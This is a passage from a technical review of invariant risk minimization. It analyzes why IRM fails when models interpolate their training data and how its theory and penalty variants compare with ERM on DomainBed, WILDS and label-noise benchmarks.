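
$$\theta_2>-\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{288\,N_2}}.$$

The last condition is restrictive. For environments of equal size and the largest margin allowed, it requires $\theta_2 > -1/96$, so the second environment can weaken or remove the misleading relation but can reverse it only slightly. The theorem covers every $\theta_2$ only if the first environment is about 4,600 times as large as the second, which means at least 304,000 examples in the first.

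An invariant classifier that fits all the training data exists in this model. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, $\mu_c$ is one. But the training data do not contain enough information to distinguish an invariant classifier from the others that fit.

### Why every training example pulls the wrong way

The proof uses the fact that, in a very high-dimensional space, a direction chosen without knowledge of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ is nearly orthogonal to both. Any part of the weight vector that is not a combination of training examples therefore has almost no effect on predictions on new examples, so we can write $w=\sum_i\beta_i\,y_i\,x_i$.

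The second step concerns the weights $\beta_i$. If the noise is scaled so that $\sigma^2=1/d$, each example's noise has length close to 1 and is nearly orthogonal to every other example's noise. The score of training example $i$ is therefore about $\beta_i$, plus a small contribution from the shared signal. To classify every training example correctly with a clear margin, the classifier needs almost all of the weights to be positive.

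Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sums of the weights in the two environments. The classifier's reliance on the environment-dependent direction is about $\|\mu_s\|^2(B_1+\theta_2B_2)$. An invariant classifier must have zero reliance on this direction, which is impossible if $\theta_2\ge0$ and both sums are positive.

The simulations of Wald and colleagues use $N_1=800$, $N_2=100$ and $\theta_2=0$, with $\mu_s$ twice as long as $\mu_c$. In very high dimensions, the max-margin classifier approaches equal weights on all examples, which makes the environment-dependent part of the average score $4\times800/900\approx3.6$ times as large as the invariant part. When the relation reverses ($\theta=-1$), the average score has the wrong sign and the classifier does worse than chance.

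In this case, a classifier with a smaller margin can avoid the failure. If the examples from environment 2 get more than 24 times the weight of the others, the invariant part becomes the larger one. That classifier still fits every training example, but its margin is only about an eighth of the largest possible. The theorem rules out such exceptions by fixing the margin first and then making the environment-dependent signal strong enough relative to the invariant one. It therefore shows that no interpolating rule is reliable across all such problems, but it does not show that all interpolating classifiers fail on any single problem.

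This argument is also the reason for the condition on $\theta_2$. If environment 2 clearly reverses the relation, positive weights can cancel, and a classifier can be both interpolating and invariant. But if environment 2 is tiny, its examples would need such large weights that the margin would fall below $\gamma$.

### Fitting in two stages

The algorithm in the first part of the theorem splits each environment's data in half. In stage 1, it averages $y\,x$ over one half of each environment, which gives two weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$. In stage 2, it uses the other halves to choose two numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$, the larger in absolute value being 1 or -1, and returns $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. These numbers maximize the average score, subject to positive examples getting the same average score in both environments. The invariance constraint therefore acts on only two parameters, which are too few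 to memorize the data.

Take $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=\tfrac12$. With enough data, the constraint forces $v_1=-\tfrac12$ and $v_2=1$, so the signal in the combined vector is

$$-\tfrac12(\mu_c+\mu_s)+\left(\mu_c+\tfrac12\mu_s\right)=\tfrac12\,\mu_c.$$

The environment-dependent part cancels, but the examples used for $w_1$ now have negative weights. At the theorem's signal strengths, the classifier gets these examples wrong, even though it is right on nearly all new ones. Any pressure to fit the training set therefore works against this solution.

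The method achieves invariance by giving up some of the signal. With $\theta_2=0.9$, only a tenth of $\mu_c$ would remain, and the noise in the averages would matter much more. The guarantee assumes that $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by more than 0.1.

Wald and colleagues trained linear models in simulations of increasing dimension, with 15 random seeds per setting. They used ERM, IRMv1, V-REx, GroupDRO and two methods that match feature distributions across environments, MMD and CORAL. In low dimensions, the invariance objectives had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. Once the dimension passed about 100, the models began to fit all the training data and this advantage shrank. IRMv1 became practically identical to ERM. The two-stage method, with a V-REx penalty in the second stage, did not fit all the training data and kept learning robust classifiers as the dimension grew.

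The Waterbirds experiment uses a model closer to a deep network. A fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 turns each image into 512 features, a random ReLU layer maps these to between 50 and 2,500 random features, and training fits only a logistic regression on top. Wald and colleagues penalized the gap between the classifier's miss rates for waterbirds on water and on land. With fewer than about 1,000 random features, the penalty reduced this gap. With 1,000 or more, the classifier fitted all 4,795 training images and the penalty had no useful effect. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the gap by an average of 20% at every size.

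This is evidence for the mechanism outside the Gaussian model, because the failure begins where interpolation begins. It is weaker evidence for the remedy, which reduced the gap by only 20%. This version also used the whole training set in both stages, so it did not test the benefit of held-out data.

The earlier analyses missed this failure because they assumed unlimited data. Linearity cannot be the reason, since the theorem also uses a linear model and linear classifiers, with Gaussian noise. Wald and colleagues expect the result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but do not prove it.

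### Does a larger network make the failure worse?

Larger networks can memorize more, so one would expect more failures. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this for ordinary training in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, using simulations and two image datasets. Increasing model size well past zero training error lowered average test error but could raise it for minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. The proportions of majority and minority examples and the signal-to-noise ratio of the spurious correlation drove the effect. In a linear analysis, they trace the harm to a bias toward memorizing as few examples as possible.

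Discarding part of the majority solved the problem, but giving the minority more weight did not. In the earlier max-margin example, 90 training examples follow the correlation and 10 break it. Counting each exception nine times does not change the classifier, because a max-margin classifier depends on which examples it must fit, not on how they are weighted. Keeping only 10 of the 90 removes the correlation, and the classifier's weight on the environment-dependent coordinate falls to zero. This discards 80 examples, a tradeoff that Sagawa and colleagues describe as a tension between using large models and using all the data.

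*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) extends results for regularized linear regression to overparameterized nonlinear models trained by ERM. This suggests that a linear model with the right regularization can represent some effects of their size, which is encouraging for applying linear analyses to deep networks. The paper also proves that relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when the test data come from the training distribution, so held-out data from the training environments may not reveal this reliance.

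Two methods are meant to make IRM itself resistant to memorization. One is Bayesian IRM, by Lin and colleagues, which computes the penalty from a probability distribution over last layers instead of from a single last layer. When an environment has little data, many last layers remain plausible, and the penalty accounts for that uncertainty. They report consistent and significant gains over earlier IRM methods on four datasets. In later experiments by Yoshida and Slavakis, Bayesian IRM averaged 68.8% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for IRMv1.

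Sparse IRM, a 2022 method by Zhou and colleagues, reduces the network's capacity instead. Yoshida and Slavakis describe it as pruning a large model so that it can no longer fit all the training data, which allows the IRMv1 penalty to work. Pruning helps only if it keeps the weights on the invariant feature and removes those on spurious features. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) argues that when spurious correlations are strong, a network trained to be sparse tends to keep both sets of weights, because both reduce the training loss.

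Network size had little effect on IRMv1 in the most direct comparison. Yoshida and Slavakis trained a three-layer network with about 0.3 million parameters and a ResNet-18 with about 11.7 million on Colored MNIST. IRMv1 reached 65.7% test accuracy with the small network and 64.7% with the large one, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. ERM reached 30.9% with the large network, so the extra capacity had not reduced IRMv1 to ERM.

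A network that can memorize its training data thus does not necessarily do so. Yoshida and Slavakis used a penalty strength of one million, which may have kept the network from fitting the flipped labels. They also chose settings using held-out data from the test environment, which favors runs that avoided memorization.

### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis propose a different repair. They replace IRMv1's penalty, which squares an environment's average gradient, with the average of the squared gradients of single examples:

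$$J_e=\mathbb E_e\left[\left|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell\big(w\cdot\Phi(x),y\big)\right|^2\right].$$

Because $J_e$ is a plain average over examples, its value for a mixture of environments is the average of their separate values, weighted by their shares of the mixture. Two variants of IRMv1 use this to simulate environments beyond those in the data. mm-IRMv1 allows negative mixing weights down to a limit and penalizes the worst result. If $J_e$ is 0.2 and 0.4 in two environments and the lowest weight allowed is $-0.5$, the penalty is $1.5\times0.4-0.5\times0.2=0.5$, as if there were a third environment worse than both. v-IRMv1 penalizes both the sum of the $J_e$ and their variance.

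On images, the test accuracies with a ResNet-18 were as follows. Colored FashionMNIST is the clothing counterpart of Colored MNIST.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.7% |
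| Bayesian IRM with the v penalty | 69.0% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 56.6% |

The gain on Colored MNIST is larger than the variation between runs. Most of the other gains are not, and ERM has the highest average on PACS.

Yoshida and Slavakis also observed that IRMv1's penalty was close to zero in the last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST, while its test accuracy stayed below that of their methods. They conclude that IRMv1 had overfitted the training environments. But the invariant predictor also has a penalty of zero, so a low penalty alone doesn't show overfitting. Training accuracy would help to distinguish the two cases, because it would be near 100% for a network that had memorized the flipped labels and about 75% for one that used only shape.

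The new penalty also cannot prevent memorization. For a single example with the logistic loss, the gradient approaches zero only if the output is near zero or the network classifies the example correctly with high confidence. A network that fits every example with a margin of 10 has a $J_e$ of about 0.0000002 in each environment, so the sum, the maximum and the variance are all close to zero. The invariant predictor for Colored MNIST has a $J_e$ of 0.23, because it must be wrong on the flipped labels. At its optimum, the new penalty therefore favors memorization over invariance even more strongly than IRMv1 does. Resistance to interpolation probably does not explain the higher accuracy.

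The method has a better case when environments are similar. Yoshida and Slavakis tested this on a regression problem with five causes and five effects of the target, with 1,000 examples per environment. Environments differ in a noise level $e$. The table gives the average squared error of the learned weights on the causes, then that on the effects:

| Noise levels in training | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
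|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42, 0.69 | 1.15, 0.58 | 1.01, 0.56 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.18, 0.57 | 0.78, 0.33 | 0.74, 0.37 |

Extrapolation reduces nearly all the errors, but they were large to begin with. A model with all weights at zero would have an error of 1 on the causes and 0 on the effects. In the second row, even the better method does no better than this on the causes and much worse on the effects. The results vary a lot across the three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.84 for IRMv1's first value.

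These models have only ten weights, far too few to memorize the examples, so interpolation is not the problem. IRMv1 did worse with five similar environments than with two very different ones, which is consistent with what Choe and colleagues found on Colored MNIST.

### More examples or more environments?

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* gives the most explicit account of how much data IRM needs. In it, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) relax IRM's constraint so that the penalty may be as large as a small number $\epsilon$. They assume a finite set $\mathcal H$ of candidate models. For linear data with causes and effects of the label or with hidden common causes, IRM finds a predictor within a distance of $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the optimal invariant one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples exceeds

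$$\frac{16\,L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

Here $L'$ is the largest possible gradient on a single example. Halving the distance to the right predictor requires dividing $\epsilon$ by 4, which takes 16 times as much data. ERM stays biased in this setting with any amount of data. If the relation between the full input and the label never changes, both methods converge to the right predictor and need about the same number of examples.

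The formula gives a conservative sample size. If outputs and labels lie between $-1$ and $1$, then $L'=4$ for the squared loss. With a million candidate models, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula requires about 7.8 million examples.

It also assumes varied environments, and more examples from the same environments cannot replace them. The guarantee for linear models needs at least as many environments as input variables, which would be 392 for the images in the original Colored MNIST. If the label depends on a polynomial of degree $p$ in the hidden causes, the number of environments has to grow like the number of input variables to the power $p$.

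Ahuja and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on four versions of Colored MNIST, with two training environments and 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. When color depended on the label or on the label noise, ERM did badly at every sample size and IRM did better. When color depended only on the label noise, IRM's test error was 0.45 and ERM's was 0.7, so IRM was only slightly better than guessing. When the correlation between color and label came from how the images were selected, and the label remained a fixed function of the image, neither method was clearly better.

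These guarantees do not apply to networks that interpolate. A set of models that can fit any labeling of $N$ examples contains at least $2^N$ models, so $\log|\mathcal H|$ is at least $0.69N$. The number of examples required then grows in proportion to $N$ and, with $L'=4$, always exceeds $N$. The guarantee relies on the measured penalty being close to the true one for every candidate model, which no longer holds when a network can memorize the sample.

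More examples can eliminate the failure that Wald and colleagues describe. Their proof requires the squared lengths of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ to be below a constant divided by $N$. For fixed signals and a fixed dimension, a large enough sample violates this condition, and eventually the model can no longer fit every example. Adding environments may not help, because if $\theta$ is nonnegative in every environment and positive in at least one, its values cannot cancel under positive weights, however many environments there are. An environment in which the relation reverses could help if it has enough examples.

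More examples per environment also reduce the chance differences that made stable features look environment-dependent in Wang, He and Cui's experiments. Avoiding the failure in the threshold theorem requires more environments, however many examples each one has.

The two remedies are easy to confuse because each new hospital adds both patients and an environment, and either could explain an improvement. Varying the number of hospitals while holding the total number of images, the network, and the length of training constant would separate the two effects. Enlarging the network along with the dataset could let it fit every training example again and cancel the benefit of the extra examples.

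## Do failures on realistic benchmarks have the causes that the theory names?

For photographs, medical scans and text, nobody can list the invariant features or calculate the optimal invariant predictor. Researchers therefore judge invariance objectives by their accuracy in an environment left out of training. Since 2020, IRM has mostly matched ERM or done worse on this measure. Test accuracy alone does not show why, and some of the most likely reasons have little to do with the linear failure theorems.

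### DomainBed and WILDS

Early comparisons of methods for generalizing to new environments used different datasets, networks and tuning rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test bed, DomainBed, which started with seven datasets and nine methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also co-wrote the IRM paper. Each DomainBed run trains a model on all but one of a dataset's environments and tests it on the remaining one.

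DomainBed users can choose settings such as the penalty strength with held-out examples from the training environments, by leaving out one training environment at a time, or with examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing these settings. When they implemented everything carefully, ERM achieved state-of-the-art performance on all the datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

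WILDS (Koh et al., 2021) extended such tests to ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and tissue samples. Methods that excelled on synthetic tasks still lost much of their accuracy in its new environments. The difference between IRMv1 and ERM on its Camelyon17 hospital images was well within the variation between runs.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

IRM now appears in new papers mainly as a baseline. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists these accuracies for a ResNet-50, with settings chosen on the training environments:

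| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 83.8% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 66.6% | 58.2% | 68.6% |
| TerraIncognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 47.2% | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| DomainNet | Style of image | 41.6% | 30.6% | 41.7% |
| Average | | 59.8% | 52.2% | 60.8% |

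IRM does much worse than ERM here, although results differ by dataset. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports 77.5% for ERM and 78.5% for IRM. Fishr, which compares gradient variances across environments, scores a point higher than ERM on average. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer raises ERM's average by 2.1 points, twice the gain from using Fishr.

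Pretraining also leaves less for any objective to improve. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached 95.1% with ERM and 95.2% with IRM on the photographs in PACS. These photographs resemble the ImageNet pretraining images, so the network was close to its maximum accuracy before any training on PACS. With a frozen extractor, ERM reached 93% on the photographs but only 38% to 66% on the other three styles. The tie on photographs is therefore not evidence for or against IRM. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also objects that the usual definition of the task does not cover pretrained weights, even though the test environment is supposed to be unseen.

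The largest image models leave even less room to improve on ERM. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) lists CLIP-pretrained transformers among the most widely used starting points for vision tasks. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a linear classifier trained by ERM with a large CLIP model gets 98.6% on PACS. Another objective could therefore add at most 1.4 points.

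That paper tests a method that gives the classifier information about which environment an image comes from, whereas IRM uses one classifier for all environments. The extra information raised accuracy on PACS from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 model, from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one, and not at all with the large CLIP model. These results show that PACS can no longer distinguish good objectives from bad ones when the pretrained model is strong enough, but they do not show how IRM would do with such models.

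### Five explanations and their predictions

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, point out that standard evaluations do not separate the factors behind poor performance, and they propose splitting the error into components. For IRM, five explanations are plausible, and each predicts something that the others do not:

| Why IRM does not beat ERM | Observation that would support this explanation |
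|---|---|
| Too few environments | More environments, with the same total number of images, help IRM more than ERM |
| Useful features not learned | Even a last layer trained with data from the test environment does badly, and better features help ERM and IRM alike |
| Overfitting removes the penalty | The network fits even deliberately flipped labels, and stopping earlier helps |
| Poor optimization or tuning | Another optimizer or a wider search reaches a better value of the same objective, and test accuracy rises with it |
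| Relying on environment-dependent features does little harm | Models that are more accurate in training environments are also more accurate in the test environment |

Several explanations for a failure can be true at once, even on one dataset. On DomainNet, for instance, IRM is 11 points behind ERM when the whole network is trained, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found it about 2 points ahead on frozen features. Both comparisons used five training environments, so the number of environments cannot explain the deficit. It must come from what the penalty does to the feature extractor or from the difficulty of training the extractor.

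### Has anyone varied the number of environments?

None of the benchmark comparisons above varies the number of training environments while keeping the rest of the data fixed. Under DomainBed's protocol, every method trains on three environments of each four-environment dataset. Comparing datasets doesn't isolate the effect of the number of environments either. IRM's deficit is largest on DomainNet, which has the most training environments of the four datasets, but DomainNet may also have many more environment-dependent features.

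*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) comes closest to testing this on realistic images, because it compares versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with two and four environments. In the two-environment versions, both environments mix all four combinations of label and background (gender in CelebA), and one contains twice as many of the unusual combinations as the other. In the four-environment versions, each combination is its own environment. On Waterbirds, going from two environments to four raised worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 86.7% for ERM and from 78.5% to 87.0% for IRM. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points for ERM and 13 for IRM.

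The gain may not come from having more environments, because the definition of an environment changed along with the number. Qiao and Low's version of ERM gives every environment equal weight, so turning the four groups into environments also balances the data. Balance alone could produce the gain, as in last-layer retraining. Each of the four environments also contains only one label, whereas the threshold theorem assumes that both labels occur in every environment.

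A synthetic experiment shows why counting the training environments would not be enough to tell whether a failure has the cause that the theory names. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a third training environment to Colored MNIST. When color agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, the methods still did far worse on their worst environment than on a typical one. Most of that gap disappeared when color instead disagreed with the label 80% of the time.

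This improvement doesn't require an invariance objective. In the first case, color agrees with the label in 80% of the pooled training images and shape in 75%. In the second case, color agrees in only 63%, so even ERM should prefer shape. Adding hospitals to a training set would introduce the same confound unless the average strength of the misleading relation stayed constant.

### Label noise as a test for memorization

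Qiao and Low set out to explain when invariance objectives should beat ERM, and their answer involves wrong labels. Consider $n$ training examples, of which a share $\gamma$ follows the misleading correlation, and flip each label with probability $\eta$. A classifier that uses only invariant features has to memorize the $n\eta$ flipped examples. A classifier that uses only the environment-dependent feature has to memorize the correctly labeled exceptions and the flipped examples that used to follow the correlation. The difference is

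$$n\left[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta-\eta\right]=n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, the invariant classifier has to memorize 10 fewer examples than the spurious one when all labels are correct, but only 5 fewer when a quarter are flipped. Training favors small weights, as in the max-margin example, and memorizing examples requires larger weights. Label noise therefore reduces the advantage of the invariant feature, which usually needs larger weights than the spurious feature. In Qiao and Low's linear simulations, errors in the minority groups rose sharply with label noise and fell with more data.

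IRMv1 can resist this kind of memorization. For an example with a positive label and an output of $\phi$ (the log-odds), they write its training gradient as the ERM gradient times

$$1-2\lambda\,\phi\,\big(1-\sigma(\phi)\big)\big(1-\phi\,\sigma(\phi)\big),$$

where $\sigma(\phi)$ is the predicted probability. At $\lambda=100$, this factor is negative for outputs between about 0.01 and 1.26, so training pushes the prediction back toward 50%. Above 1.26, where the predicted probability is 78%, the factor is positive again and nothing stops the network from becoming more confident.

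The formula treats each example as a whole environment, but the actual penalty squares the average gradient over an environment, which changes the conclusion. Suppose a quarter of the labels are flipped, and the network has fitted the other examples with high confidence and now learns all the flipped ones together. At $\lambda=10{,}000$, the penalty peaks at about 48 per environment, which is a serious obstacle. If the network instead learns a single flipped image among 25,000, the penalty peaks at about $10^{-6}$. The objective therefore permits memorization one image at a time, but only an experiment can show whether training proceeds that way.

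Memorizing every training label would satisfy the IRM and V-REx penalties, but networks trained with those penalties mostly did not do this on Colored MNIST. Qiao and Low trained small convolutional networks for 20,000 steps with a quarter of the labels flipped. ERM memorized many of the flipped labels, while IRM and V-REx memorized few. Both were clearly more accurate than ERM in the test environment when labels were noisy, but ERM was competitive when there was almost no noise.

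The advantage disappeared on realistic images. The networks were pretrained ResNet-50s, and the table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset and environments | Flipped labels | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two mixed | none | 81.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| Waterbirds, two mixed | 10% | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| Waterbirds, four groups | none | 86.7% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Waterbirds, four groups | 10% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
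| CelebA, two mixed | none | 71.7% | 75.4% | 73.9% |
| CelebA, two mixed | 10% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| CelebA, four groups | none | 88.1% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| CelebA, four groups | 10% | 63.1% | 59.3% | 60.2% |

As noise increases, IRM does worse relative to ERM in three of the four pairs and stays behind it in the fourth, whereas it should gain on ERM if resistance to noise were useful here. V-REx, however, gains on ERM in the two mixed versions. On PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, IRM was 0.4 to 4.1 points behind ERM with 10% and 25% of the labels flipped. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and ignores environments, had the best average at every noise level, though ERM tied with it once.

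These results count against overfitting as the general explanation. On Waterbirds, Qiao and Low found that all methods, including ERM, memorized fewer flipped labels than on Colored MNIST. They suggest that pretraining and data augmentation shorten training, so it ends before the network memorizes much. Overfitting could still make the penalty ineffective in larger networks or longer runs. Few benchmark studies report the direct check, which is to flip some training labels and count how many of the flipped labels the network reproduces.

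Qiao and Low also suspect that their mixed environments were too similar, because the strength of the misleading correlation differed by less than 2 points. The earlier calculation for a color-only predictor supports this. With agreement rates of 94% and 96%, the penalized gradients are $\pm0.018$, about a quarter of those in Colored MNIST, so the penalty is 15 times smaller. At the same $\lambda$, IRMv1 would barely penalize reliance on the background, even with unlimited data.

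### Optimization and tuning

For realistic networks, poor tuning is hard to rule out as a cause of failure. DomainBed's standard search tries 20 random combinations of settings per method and repeats the search three times. If only 5% of the combinations work well for IRM, a search of 20 misses all of them more than a third of the time. Qiao and Low acknowledge that the search may be too small, because their GroupDRO results on Waterbirds and CelebA were far below published ones. However, they chose settings using examples from the test distribution, so the usual objection that validation on training environments favors weak penalties does not apply to their results.

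The optimizer could also be at fault. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) proposed BLOC-IRM, which simplifies IRM's inner optimization problem instead of replacing it with a penalty as IRMv1 does. Yoshida and Slavakis included it in their comparison with a ResNet-18:

| Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
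| BLOC-IRM | 67.2% | 71.3% | 51.2% |

If IRMv1's approximation were the main cause of the failures, BLOC-IRM should do better than IRMv1 on all three datasets, but it does so only on Colored MNIST. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because the VLCS result varied by 5 points between runs and BLOC-IRM may be harder to train on photographs. The results also provide little evidence about tuning.

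Yoshida and Slavakis also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's stated confidence and its accuracy. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 lowered this error in the test environment from 58 points to 10. On PACS it was 13 points for ERM and 15 for IRMv1, and on VLCS it was about 22 and 23. A predictor that satisfied IRM's constraint in the test environment would gain little from having its outputs rescaled, but rescaling would probably help one whose confidence is off by 15 or 23 points. IRMv1 therefore seems not to have found an invariant predictor on PACS or VLCS. This matters for the last explanation, under which IRM could have succeeded without improving accuracy.

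### Benchmarks on which the shortcut still works

A test environment can be new without making environment-dependent features harmful. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds of shift distinguished by an earlier benchmark, OoDBench+. In a *diversity shift*, the test inputs come from a region that training did not cover, such as sketches when the training images were photographs. In a *correlation shift*, a misleading relation between a feature and the label changes or reverses, as the relation between color and label does in Colored MNIST.

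Yoshida and Slavakis classify their two colored tasks as correlation shifts and PACS and VLCS as diversity shifts. IRMv1 did much better than ERM on the colored tasks and about as well on the other two. These results are consistent with the idea that ERM's shortcuts do little harm on PACS and VLCS. They are equally consistent with the threshold theorem, because the colored tasks have a single obvious environment-dependent feature, while photographs may have hundreds.

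Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make the argument about harmless shortcuts precise. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If environment-dependent features did serious harm, relying on them would raise training accuracy and lower test accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. One of these conditions, as described in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the misleading correlation reverses in the test environment or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough.

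The linear-Gaussian model shows how far is enough. Take one invariant and one environment-dependent feature, each with mean $y$ and variance 1 in training. ERM gives them equal weight. In the test environment, the second feature has mean $ym$. The table compares three classifiers:

| Value of $m$ | Invariant feature only | Half weight on the second feature | Equal weights (ERM) |
|---|---|---|---|
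| 1 (training) | 84% | 91% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 89% | 90% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| −1 | 84% | 67% | 50% |

ERM is less accurate than the invariant classifier when $1+m<\sqrt2$, or $m<0.41$, so the relation has to lose more than half its strength but need not reverse. At $m=0.8$, the three classifiers have the same ranking in training and test, so the benchmark shows accuracy on the line. An IRM network that found the optimal invariant predictor exactly would be 6 points less accurate than ERM. At $m=-1$, the ranking reverses and the same network would be 34 points more accurate than ERM.

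Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. It illustrates the missing kind of test with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a network that relies on the tube would miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. Salaudeen and colleagues list a few datasets that meet their conditions and recommend building more around natural interventions such as a pandemic.

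The argument weakens much of the evidence against IRM, since a benchmark that rewards shortcuts cannot show whether IRM removes them. A harmless shortcut explains why ERM does well, but the calibration errors on PACS and VLCS suggest that IRMv1 failed at its intended task there. A harmless shortcut would also explain the deficit on DomainNet only if the discarded features were worth 11 points.

Accuracy on the line is also an imperfect diagnostic for harmful shortcuts. According to *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative, so the absence of accuracy on the line does not prove that a benchmark contains a harmful shortcut. A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line may still contain one, because averages can hide failures. If a better model raises accuracy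 from 80% to 95% on half of the test images but lowers it from 60% to 50% on the other half, average accuracy still rises from 70% to 72.5%.

On real benchmarks, models with higher training-environment accuracy can do worse on some subsets of the test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, and some that they found contained more than half of the test set. A search of this kind can pick up chance patterns, but they report that the subsets are semantically coherent. For example, MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that improved overall but got worse for patients with pleural conditions.

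ERM's shortcuts may therefore reduce accuracy on some subsets of a benchmark even when the average shows no harm. Comparing IRM with ERM on just those subsets would be a much better test than another average. If IRM is more accurate there and less accurate elsewhere, it is removing shortcuts but lowering average accuracy. If it is less accurate there too, it is not removing them.

### Labels, language models and invariance

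In November 2026, Lopez-Paz attributed IRM's limited success partly to how little information labels contain, and suggested that language models could do better because their answers can include the reasoning.

The benchmark results do not fit a simple version of the claim about labels, in which IRM fails because labels carry too few bits. A label carries at most 1 bit with two classes, 2.8 bits with 7 and 6 bits with 65. If this were the cause, IRM should compare better with ERM when there are more classes. But its main success is on Colored MNIST, which has two classes, and its deficit grows from 2.7 points on PACS (7 classes) to 8.4 on Office-Home (65). These datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Last-layer retraining is stronger evidence, because ordinary labels were enough to find a good classifier once the data were balanced. The training data lacked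 examples that break the correlation, and longer labels would not make up for that unless they described the features involved.

Lopez-Paz sketches that last possibility for language models. The model proposes several contexts for a question, such as the viewpoints of three medical specialists, answers in each, and extracts what the answers have in common. If they share nothing, it should abstain. An optional final step trains the model on the common answer. A model's stated reasoning can reveal a shortcut directly, for instance when it includes the water behind a bird as the basis for identifying a waterbird.

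Lopez-Paz presents no experiments, and his proposal depends on the model's stated reasoning matching the reasoning it actually used. The proposal also has no penalty or shared last layer, so the failure theorems for IRM do not apply to it directly. One of their lessons still applies, because contexts generated by a single model may all repeat an error from its training text, which would then look invariant. Lopez-Paz concedes that exposing such errors would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

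He also argues that more data would not make invariance objectives unnecessary, because the world keeps producing new environments. The opposing view is that enough data would show a model every correlation in every environment. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models with better results on familiar data tend to have better results on unfamiliar data. We would expect this if the opposing view were right, but it is another case of accuracy on the line and has the same weakness as evidence. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and colleagues also found misleading correlations in a dataset of online comments.

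*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* statistically controls for in-domain performance before comparing results on different test sets. The same adjustment would help in judging an invariance objective for language models, because it would separate gains in robustness from gains in general ability.
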